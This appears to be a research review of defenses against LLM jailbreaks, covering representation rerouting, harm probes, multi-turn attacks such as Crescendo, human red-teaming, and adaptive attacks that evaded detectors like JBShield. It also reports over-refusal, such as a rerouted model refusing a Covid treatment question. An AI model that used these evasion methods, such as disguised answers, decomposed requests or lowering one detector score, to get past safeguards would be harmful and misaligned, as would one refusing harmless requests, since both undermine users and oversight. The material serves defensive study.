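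Defenders therefore use an approximation of B, which Kim and colleagues write as a second set, B̂. A defense can then fail in two ways. It may let through something in B̂, or it may enforce B̂ perfectly and miss outputs that are in B but not in B̂. The approximations can be poor. Several early studies counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". HarmBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues used, has a trained classifier, and Kim and colleagues ran it on a Llama 2 chat model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. It flagged 64.3 percent of them as harmful. (Zou and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand.)

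A defender can also get a perfect score by adopting the evaluator's definition of a forbidden output, so a perfect score may mean only that the defense and the test make the same mistakes. On one test of toxic language, five models produced toxic text between 32 and 92 percent of the time. When Kim and colleagues filtered the outputs with the program that the test uses for scoring, all five rates fell to zero.

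Zou and colleagues write that they need to cover only a "well defined set" of outputs, but in their method the training examples define that set. They tested how far the protection extends by dividing the examples into six categories of harm and training a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests from its own category well. Its success on other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its own, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. This gap in coverage is more manageable than the gaps left by training against particular attacks, because a developer can list harmful topics in advance much more easily than attacks that nobody has invented yet.

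### When the meaning of an output depends on the prompt

If B is a fixed set of texts, an attack can succeed by getting the model to repeat a harmful text that the user pasted into the prompt. The user learns nothing from the copy, and Rando and colleagues call this a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful weakness. To exclude it, the definition of harm would have to account for what the prompt already contained. The defender can avoid the problem by making the model refuse to repeat such texts, though this would hinder people who want to translate or moderate them. The problem matters more for evaluators, who may count these trivial attacks as successes.

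Disguised answers are a more serious problem. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, X, which is forbidden, and Y, which is allowed. If the model swaps them and the user knows this, Y carries the content of X, and a filter that receives only Y cannot detect the swap. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if a model can apply any reversible code to its output, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse, the filter must allow every output or none.

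The result applies to filters that see only the output. Glukhov and colleagues point out that it does not cover filters that also see the prompt, and that they did not consider methods that read a model's internal representations.

Anthropic met this problem with an earlier safeguard for its Claude models. The safeguard used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past it by having the model disguise its answers, sometimes so well that the output made no sense without the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the prompt. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the new one in 226,000, about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two is a small number and the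 systems protected different Claude models.

These cases show that B can't be a fixed set of texts, but the defender can define it as a set of meanings instead. Bomb instructions written in code would then belong to B, whatever the prompt. A model presumably has to work out the content before disguising it, so its internal states might reveal the content even when the text doesn't. This makes the defender's claim about representations even more important than it first seemed.

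### Whether a filter can exist at all

Two recent theoretical papers address whether forbidden output can be filtered even in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden. This is because any such algorithm can serve as the filter, and a perfect filter is itself such an algorithm.

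An algorithm can check an output for banned phrases, but none can decide, for every program, whether running it would perform some harmful action. A program might do a long calculation first and act only if the calculation ends, so a perfect filter would have to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but it gives no particular reason to expect rerouting or a probe to fail. Real models stop at some maximum length, so B is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, even if it is only an impossibly long list. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate.

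*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that some language models accept harmful prompts that no much faster filter can detect. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can make quickly but that take a long computation to open. The paper constructs a model that opens such a puzzle and follows the instruction inside. A filter much faster than the model cannot distinguish the puzzle from a harmless prompt, and a developer who could run a slower filter might as well use it in place of the model.

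Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs, but only where harm is itself hard to recognize. They accept that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. They also acknowledge that the model in their proofs may behave in a contrived way, so the proofs show that some models defeat filters, but not that today's models do.

They conclude that safety cannot come from filters that have no access to the model's internals. This is a reason to at least try representation-level defenses. A probe reads the model's states after the model has solved the puzzle, so it does not need to repeat the long computation. The proof does not establish whether a probe would recognize the puzzle's contents in those states.

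### Harmful knowledge from harmless answers

Rando and colleagues argue that it remains hard to define what the model must never produce, and to check that it never does, because the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers to harmless questions. This is their reply to the argument that a developer only has to prevent a behavior.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) give the example of ransomware. The program as a whole is harmful, but its individual functions can be ordinary ones that a model should be willing to write. A user can request them in separate conversations and put them together. Even a perfect filter would block nothing, because no single output is in B. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is limited because the user has to know how the parts fit together. The smaller the parts, the more the user must know already, and a model that supplied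 only single letters would give away nothing.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much a user can learn in this way. They used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, chosen because a safety filter flagged them. A small language model played the attacker and could consult a larger one behind that filter. If the attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from p₀ to p₁, the leak is

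p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀).

A rise from 25 to 90 percent gives 0.9 × ln 3.6 ≈ 1.15. The attacker either asked a series of innocent-looking questions or used PAIR, an established automated jailbreak.

| Topic and attacking model | Leak, innocent questions | Leak, jailbreak | Filter alarms per attack, innocent questions | Filter alarms per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
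| Biology, Llama-8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry, Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Chemistry, Llama-8B | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The innocent questions leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for chemistry with Mistral-7B could be due to chance. They also set off fewer alarms. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon, so the experiment provides little evidence about the actual danger. It does show that a model can reveal information its developer wants to withhold even when it produces no forbidden output.

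Preventing such leaks also denies answers to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues analyze a safeguard that answers each request with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks 1 unit and the developer wants to allow at most 0.1 units over ten questions. If the leaks add up, each question may leak 0.01 units on average, so the model can answer only one request in a hundred. The same rate applies to honest users. This safeguard is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method that limits leaks in their sense limits what honest users can learn.

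The decomposition objection misses Zou and colleagues' main point. They claim only to stop a model from producing harmful output, and under decomposition the model produces none. Decomposition makes a successful defense less valuable, but no more likely to be broken. It also wouldn't have helped an attacker who wanted a classifier to label a cat as guacamole, so the history of image defenses has no bearing on it.

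### When the right answer depends on who is asking

Dual-use requests are the hardest case for the premise. A list of household chemicals that give off poisonous gas when mixed can warn a cleaner or help a poisoner. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on groups of prompts that share a task but suggest different intentions. The right response moves from full help to partial help to refusal as the apparent intention gets worse. Models that looked safe on average were inconsistent within these groups, and some changed their behavior after a minor rewording.

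If the same answer is right after one prompt and wrong after another, the forbidden set B becomes B(p), which depends on the prompt just as W(x) depends on the input. The list of chemicals is then forbidden only after some prompts, just as "guacamole" is a wrong label only for some inputs.

However, an attacker gains nothing by submitting a real picture of guacamole and getting the label "guacamole", while a poisoner who submits the cleaner's question gets the list. Attackers can copy any honest user's prompt, so they can get any output the model gives honest users. A defense can therefore reliably withhold only the outputs that are in B(p) for every p, a smaller set that does not depend on the prompt. The exception is when the developer verifies users' identities, because attackers cannot choose an identity as freely as they choose their words. Glukhov and colleagues recommended access controls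 of this kind in 2023.

OpenAI has moved some way toward judging outputs alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalizes unsafe answers by severity instead of trying to judge the user's intention. The resulting model answered dual-use prompts more safely than an earlier model trained to refuse, and its remaining failures were less severe. A graded penalty suits borderline chemistry better than a sharp boundary around B, but it leaves no definite set of outputs for rerouting to disable on such topics.

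The first premise therefore holds for content that a developer is willing to withhold from everyone, such as detailed instructions for weapons of mass destruction. It fails for most dual-use knowledge, because a developer who wants to help honest users has to accept that some attackers will get the same help. Even where the premise holds, nobody can define the forbidden meaning exactly, and the "purple" experiment shows that a fixed target helps little when the model does not reliably detect that it is about to produce the forbidden output.

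## Whether harmful outputs share one internal representation

A model can give away a forbidden output before writing it, but only if its internal states reliably differ from those behind acceptable outputs. This is the defender's second premise. Zou and colleagues present it as a single assumption, but it combines three claims:

1. *A harm representation exists.* The model's states differ between harmful and harmless content because of the harm, and not just because of wording or style.
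2. *It is the same for different kinds of harm.* Fraud, weapons and hate speech lead to similar states, so training on some of them protects against the rest.
3. *It is the same in every context.* If r is a harmful answer, the model's states while writing it, h(p, r), stay in one recognizable region for every prompt p.

If different kinds of harm have different internal representations, a developer can add more topics to the training set. Differences between contexts are more dangerous because the attacker chooses the context.

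### Harmfulness and refusal

The best-known early result comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they found one direction in a chat model's internal states that controls whether it refuses. Models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in a test set, but they answered many of them when this direction was removed. When it was added, they refused harmless requests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that the finding covers 13 open models.

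However, a refusal direction may only reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and a successfully jailbroken model does not refuse. Defenders need a signal of harm that is present even when the model complies.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a shared internal representation of harmfulness. They compared models' internal states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed tokens that the chat software adds. The most informative cases were harmful instructions that a model mistakenly accepted. At the end of the instruction, their states were close to those of other harmful instructions, but at the end of the prompt they were close to those of harmless instructions that the model accepted. The states therefore seem to encode harmfulness first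 and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

To test this, they used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's states while it runs. The harmfulness direction was the average state for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

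Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. On the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75 percent of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

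Other studies are less encouraging. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably suppressed the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested, and *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer. The studies may disagree partly because they measured harmfulness in different places. Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the instruction was the only token position they tried that tracked harmfulness correctly in all their models.

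These experiments mostly measure how a model represents requests, but the defender's premise is that harmful answers share one internal representation. The difference matters because some attacks never include a request that looks harmful.

### What a harm probe learns

Probes often detect harmful text accurately. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 percent on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper concludes that the model's hidden states already contain safety information that simple classifiers can use. But a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, and harm may not be the only difference between them.

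Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, then tested them on datasets the probes had not seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests the probe caught. Dolly contains only harmless requests.

| Model | Same collections as in training | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
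|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 87.6% |

Training on a different set of harmful questions gave even worse results, with the probe on Llama-3.1-70B catching 0.5 percent of the HarmBench requests.

To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues first tried a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored above 95 percent on most of the original collections, so the task hardly required a language model's internal states. Next they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly classified only 21 percent of the altered HarmBench requests as harmless. The figure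 rose to 98 percent when GPT-4o also rephrased them, which showed that the probe had mostly learned how people word harmful requests.

A trained model does seem to represent something close to harm, but a probe with poorly matched training data can miss it. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tested harm directions at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. On ordinary test data, the directions separated harmful from harmless text very well even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, so they must have picked up differences in wording. On Wang and colleagues' harmful requests and their harmless rewrites, which share the same structure, performance started near chance and rose fairly steadily with training.

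Some of what probes detect may also come from chat training. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) took probes that read a chat model's states while it answers and applied them to the version of that model from before chat training. The chance that a harmful example ranked above a harmless one (0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.94 to 0.72 for Mistral and from 1.00 to 0.70 for Llama. Models without chat training can also write harmful text, so a model can probably do so without the states that these probes recognize best.

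### Different kinds of harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the problem of poorly matched data by using pairs of requests with nearly the same wording. One pair asks for a plan to grow either cannabis or tomatoes indoors. For each of 11 categories of harm, they subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. This gave a direction v for the category. They did the same for all categories together to get a general harm direction, g, which they scaled to length 1. Then they removed the general part from each category:

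remainder = v − (v·g)g.

If g is (1, 0) and v is (3, 4), for example, the remainder is (0, 4).

For some categories of harm, adding the remainder to a harmless instruction's states made the instruction seem harmful to the model. This would not happen if all harm had a single representation, because the remainder would then contain only the topic. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points. The increase for illegal activity was 5.1 points, and the remainders for several categories had almost no effect. The categories ranked similarly in all three models tested, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

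Different kinds of harm partly share a representation, but some also have a harm signal of their own. Maruyama and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3. Violence, financial crime, drugs and nonviolent crime had similar directions, while the direction for privacy violations remained distinct throughout training. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports accurate probes for 55 narrower kinds of harm. But there were only ten prompts for each kind, and the comparison prompts were ordinary instructions, so differences in wording could account for much of that accuracy.

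Refusal is somewhat more uniform than harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that refusal directions vary less between categories than harmfulness directions do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction is probably still too simple a description, since Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal (cited in *Minionese*, 2026).

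In Zou and colleagues' experiment with six categories of harm, protection on Llama-3-8B carried over best between similar categories. This fits the mixed evidence, since a shared component would explain why protection carries over at all, and separate components would explain why it weakens as categories become less similar. Mistral-7B was less sensitive to the choice of category, so how much different harms have in common may vary between models.

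Another result from Park and colleagues is relevant to rerouting, which pushes harmful states to a right angle from their old direction at particular layers. Each remainder was at a right angle to the general harm direction at the layer where they added it, but at later layers the states usually moved toward that direction, and by more than when they added random vectors at the same angle. Later layers can therefore produce a harm signal from an earlier change that contained none. Park and colleagues did not test rerouted models, but their finding shows that pushing states to a right angle at one layer does not guarantee that the harmful content is gone from later layers.

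### The same answer after different conversations

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested the claim about context most directly. They used Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually approaches the forbidden content over several turns. For each of ten forbidden goals, they ran 20 automated attempts against the original Llama-3-8B and 20 against Zou and colleagues' rerouted version. The attacks succeeded 64.2 percent of the time on the original model and 54.2 percent on the rerouted one. In Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests, attacks on the rerouted model had succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on average.

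Success rates for individual goals on the rerouted model ranged from 7.1 to 94.4 percent, and one goal was easier to reach on the rerouted model than on the original. These differences are uncertain because each goal had so few attempts, and chance could also explain part of the ten-point gap between the two models. Another language model judged the answers and did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

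For that reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran five more attacks by hand and checked that the rerouted model had actually written the forbidden content. They then gave each model the same final answer several times, first with only the last question before it, then adding one earlier exchange at a time up to the full conversation. Because the answer's tokens never changed, any change in their representations had to come from the context.

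To measure the change, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on Zou and colleagues' collections of harmful and harmless text, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges from each. On held-out data, the probes were 99.7 percent accurate for the original model and 99.9 percent for the rerouted one. As more of the conversation came before the final answer, the probes tended to classify fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the second exchange. The exception was a conversation about firearms, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the training examples may not have covered this kind of harm. With the whole conversation included, the answers looked more like the harmless training text than the harmful text.

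The clearest comparison replaced the conversation with a direct request for the forbidden content and left the answer unchanged. In every case, the probes classified many more of the answer's tokens as harmful after the direct request.

The conversation's content seems to matter much more than how it is divided into turns. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the entire history into one user message, the results were almost identical. Hiding the model's own earlier answers made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others.

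Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have captured something other than the model's internal representation of harm. The probes were trained on complete exchanges, so they may partly detect that a user has made a harmful request, which never happens openly in a gradual conversation. The two collections also differ in style. And the researchers seem to have divided the data by token, which would put parts of the same answer into both training and test data and inflate the measured accuracy. Whatever the probes measured, the rerouted model still wrote the forbidden answers, so its training cannot have disabled the states that produced them.

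### Too little data or no common representation

One explanation is that no representation of harm stays the same across contexts. Another is that harmful states have enough in common, but Zou and colleagues' single-turn examples covered too few of them. If the data were the problem, more varied examples should help, even against attacks that were not used to generate them.

Lu and colleagues, who developed X-Boundary, tested this by rerouting three models, first with only Zou and colleagues' examples and then with additional ones. The table gives the success rates of three multi-turn attacks.

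| Model | Attack | Before rerouting | Original examples | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 58.5% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| | RedQueen | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| | Crescendo | 34.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 76.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% |
| | RedQueen | 39.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| | Crescendo | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ActorAttack | 70.0% | 46.0% | 15.0% |
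| | RedQueen | 49.5% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| | Crescendo | 40.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |

The additional examples came from ActorAttack, so the large improvement against that attack is not surprising. But the other two attacks also succeeded less often on all three models. The Crescendo rates are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests only about 50 test cases per model. The consistent direction of the change is therefore better evidence than any single drop.

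To defend against multi-turn attacks, Lu and colleagues used such attacks to obtain harmful answers from another model, then paired each answer with a single request. The added training examples therefore contained no long conversations. Training on them still made the models less likely to write such answers at the end of a conversation, so the models' internal states in the two settings must have something in common. This is evidence against the view that every context has its own, unrelated harm representation.

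The added examples also caused most of the over-refusal that X-Boundary was designed to correct. Llama-3-8B refused 36.0 percent of the harmless questions in OR-Bench with the added examples, up from 14.3 percent with the original examples alone. But when Lu and colleagues put borderline harmless questions into the retain set, the rate fell to 11.7 percent and protection stayed about the same, even without X-Boundary's extra loss. General over-refusal therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

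Rerouting was much less effective on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On an eight-billion-parameter reasoning version of Llama, rerouting lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5 to 77.5 percent, even with the added examples, while X-Boundary lowered the rate to 34.0 percent. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organize their representations differently. If so, a developer can't assume that a training method will disable the same states in every model.

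Too little data was therefore a large part of the problem, but probably not all of it. ActorAttack still succeeded about 15 percent of the time on each of the three chat models, and nobody had designed these attacks to defeat rerouting. The representation does not look independent of the attack, since the same answer had different states after different conversations. It is more plausible that harmful states in different contexts overlap enough for training to reach many of them. But if each unfamiliar kind of answer or context requires new examples, defenders will have to keep patching, which rerouting was supposed to make unnecessary.

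### Translated and encoded answers

Different internal states can produce the same output, because a state only has to contain enough information to determine the next token. Suppose a model's last state has two numbers, and the model outputs token A whenever the first is larger than the second. Then (3, 1) and (40, −7) both produce A.

Translation, by contrast, changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages and translated the answers back into English for judging. Rerouting lowered the average attack success rate from 19.3 to 3.5 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 34.1 to 7.3 percent on Mistral-7B. If the training examples were mostly in English, as seems likely, much of the harm representation carries over between languages. The evidence is weaker for languages such as Zulu, where attacks on the original Llama-3-8B succeeded only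 4.6 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The result was less clear when a key word was lightly disguised. Zou and colleagues started Mistral-7B's answer with the opening words of a harmful text and measured how far rerouting had moved the model's internal states. With normal spelling, the states changed sharply while the model was still reading the opening. When hyphens separated the letters of the key word, the states changed only after the model had begun to write, and their direction changed slightly. Rerouting still took effect before the model revealed anything harmful, but this was a single example.

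Fully encoded answers are the hardest case. A model computes each token of its answer from its internal states, so any harmful content that a reader can decode from the answer must also be recoverable from those states, though not necessarily in the same form as in a plain answer. A model that first works out the plain text and then encodes it would probably pass through states similar to those for a plain answer, but a model that had learned to write directly in the code might not. A probe trained on plain text could then miss content that a probe trained on encoded text would find.

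## What tests by adaptive attackers found

The skeptic's third premise is that researchers tested the new defenses too weakly, so readers should discount the reported robustness. Representation rerouting is a good case for checking this because Zou and colleagues had tested it under ten conditions, some with full access to the model's internals, and the models were public, so other researchers could attack the same ones. The first replies came within weeks.

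### The attack on input embeddings

The attack on input embeddings, which gives the model vectors in place of words, had succeeded only 9.6 percent of the time on the rerouted Llama-3-8B and 15.7 percent on the rerouted Mistral-7B. In July 2024 Schwinn and Geisler made three simple changes to this attack and, without tuning it, reached 100 percent on both models. *Revisiting JBShield* counts this result among those that set the standard for new defenses. The original attack had been very sensitive to step size, so a poorly chosen step size could make a vulnerable model look robust.

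The low attack success rate originally reported for the rerouted models was suspicious but not conclusive. One of the warning signs from 2018 is that an attack without limits sometimes fails. This sign applies strictly to image classifiers, which have to label whatever picture the attacker substitutes. A language model, however, could in principle avoid harmful text whatever vectors it receives, and rerouting is meant to achieve this.

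The same attack is a poor test of the defended models because it does not reliably break even the original ones. It failed on about a fifth of the requests to the ordinary Llama-3-8B and on 8 percent of those to Mistral-7B, which had almost no refusal training.

A second warning sign was that a black-box attack beat a white-box attack. On the rerouted Mistral-7B, the attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request did better than the embedding attack. Yet the embedding attack had access to the weights and could have used the vectors of ordinary words, at least for prompts of similar length.

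Schwinn and Geisler were careful about what their result meant. Users cannot run this attack on a model whose weights are private, because the company accepts text from them, not vectors. The attack also works on undefended models. The result removes the evidence that rerouting protects a model against someone who controls the embeddings, but it does not show that a prompt made of real words would work.

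### Attacks with real text

In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) tested the rerouted Llama-3-8B a few days after Gray Swan AI, the company behind the method, released it. Their own white-box attack, which uses the model's internal activations as a guide, easily broke the model, even when they required the prompt to read as fluent text.

They also noticed that all the attacks in the original paper pursued the same kind of intermediate goal. When they gave a standard search a different goal, it succeeded on the fourth variant they tried. They called this a moderate vulnerability. The experiment involved only one request, and a reader objected that it did not show how much extra work the defense creates for an attacker. The objection is fair, but one success is enough to refute a claim that a defense stops every attack.

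Their third finding was that the rerouted model refused more harmless prompts. On a sample from OR-Bench, the refusal rate rose from 4 percent to 38.5 percent. The increase was much smaller when Lu and colleagues rerouted the model themselves with the original examples, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the training run and the questions. The rerouted model tended to react to alarming words. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". On ordinary requests from real users, the refusal rates were close to those Zou and colleagues had reported.

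Like Lu and colleagues, Thompson and Sklar suspected that stricter refusals accounted for part of the improved robustness, but they thought the method generalized better than most defenses they had seen.

### People with a chat window

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced human testers much less access. The testers could hold a conversation of any length and choose among three levels of randomness in the answers, but they could not see the model's weights or probabilities, or write the beginning of its reply. Up to three testers tried each request independently, with at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as a success only if a second person and then a language model confirmed that the answer was harmful.

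The test used 240 HarmBench requests against four defenses built on Llama-3-8B. The first two were rerouting and the targeted form of latent adversarial training. The third, DeRTa, trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The fourth, Cygnet, is a closed model from Gray Swan that builds on rerouting.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three open defenses and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The human testers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4 percent of the requests, whereas every attack in the original paper had a 0 percent success rate. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than the open rerouted model, but the testers broke it more often, so automated tests can rank two defenses in the wrong order.

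The successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense, and 91.6 percent of them needed more than one turn. This is consistent with the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose automated multi-turn attack succeeded 54.2 percent of the time against the rerouted model.

Zou and colleagues had tested only single-turn conversations, so in a sense most of these attacks exceeded the original threat model, like an attack on an image that changes pixels by more than ε. But the limit ε is there to keep the image's correct label the same, and a one-turn limit has no similar purpose, since people normally use chatbots for several turns. The result makes the original figures a poor guide to how well the defense would work in practice, though it may not refute them.

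Li and colleagues warn that the gap is not a fair comparison between human and automated attacks. The automated attacks had only one turn and ran with their default settings, while the human testers had several turns and could adjust to what they saw. Some of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the human testers never had. The testers also differed in skill.

The testers had a harder time with RMU, the method for removing dangerous knowledge from models. On 43 questions about biosecurity, their success rate was 25.6 points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their rate on any of the HarmBench defenses, although they had 240 hours in total. They had no technical training in biosecurity, which probably made it harder to get useful answers and to recognize them.

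### Rerouting among twelve broken defenses

In the broadest test, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses in 2025. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers, chose the method that looked most promising for each defense, and did not try to limit computation. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, and the lowest success rate was 71 percent. Most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported rates close to zero.

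An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against rerouting on 100 percent of the HarmBench requests. In this method, a language model proposes prompts and improves from feedback about how well they worked. It needs no gradients from the defended model. The successful attacks were also checked by hand to make sure that they had not merely fooled the automated judge, so the usual doubts about attack success rates apply less here.

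Rerouting is the only one of the twelve defenses that works on internal representations. The others add instructions to the prompt, train the model to ignore commands in outside text, filter text, or hide a test from the attacker. Many of them address prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The twelve broken defenses are good evidence that researchers test defenses for language models badly, but they add only one case of a broken representation-level defense.

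Nasr and colleagues' explanation for this case is less convincing than their result. They place rerouting among the defenses that train on existing attacks, and compare it to early adversarial training for images, which failed when the attacks used in training were fixed or weak. But Zou and colleagues had already presented the method as an alternative to training against specific attacks, and their training data contain no jailbreaks. Li and colleagues also selected rerouting as a defense not optimized against any particular attack.

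The comparison with early adversarial training still partly holds for outputs. Rerouting trains on a fixed collection of harmful texts and does not search for harmful states that the collection misses. Latent adversarial training does search for new cases, within limits its developers set, but the human testers broke it too.

### Detectors that read the prompt's internal states

The image detectors of 2017 were easy to evade, which suggests that defenses that only read a model's states should be too. Two papers from 2026 tested this for language models.

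*Revisiting JBShield*, by Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar, examines JBShield, a detector that computes two scores from the model's state at the end of the prompt. One score measures how much the prompt resembles harmful requests, and the other measures how much it resembles a known type of jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0 percent on Llama-3-8B, even for an attack they had adapted to the detector. But they did not describe that attack in detail, and no code was available.

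Derya and Sunar first tried attacks that suppressed the model's refusals and ignored the detector. These succeeded at most 6.1 percent of the time, while their attack adapted to the detector succeeded 53.4 percent of the time. The harmfulness score fell below its threshold in almost all cases, and the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold in every case. The weakness was in the rule that combines the scores. The detector raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one.

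The 53.4 percent is a share of the 88 prompts that the search produced for 100 requests. Attack success rates are normally counted per request, which gives 47 percent. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples changed this rate to between 38 and 59 percent. JBShield also has a second component that tries to correct the model's internal states when the detector flags a jailbreak. With that component, the attack still worked on 27 of the 100 requests.

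Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's states align with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, giving 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers fit neither harmless prompts nor plain harmful requests, which the model would refuse anyway. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 of the prompts they had made to defeat JBShield. New attacks designed with full knowledge of the defense succeeded on only 7 of 100 requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps.

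They offer a plausible reason for this. The attacker has to weaken the refusal signal to jailbreak the model, but also has to keep it within the normal range for harmless prompts at several layers so that the prompt looks harmless. For most requests, the search could not achieve both.

The 7 percent is not a worst case, however, because most of the searches used most or all of their allotted steps, and a larger budget or a better search might succeed more often. The replacement also caught only 58 percent of prompts from PAIR, an older black-box method that produces natural-sounding text, compared with 77 percent for JBShield. Some of the 42 percent it missed might not have jailbroken the model. Even so, PAIR was not designed to evade the detector, and its prompts evaded it more often than the tailor-made white-box attack succeeded, which is reason to suspect that the white-box attack was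 weak. Derya and Sunar tested only one model and did not test attackers who control the input embeddings. They acknowledge that such attackers have defeated related detectors.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked their own detector, MTK, and four others that read a model's internal signals. They set each detector to raise false alarms on about 5 percent of harmless prompts and adapted an attack to each. The table gives the estimated share of attacks that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

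| Detector | What it reads | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | Whether the state at one layer lies in a "safe" region | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | The last layer, through a small classifier | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | The prompt's nearest neighbors at every layer | 17% | 13% |

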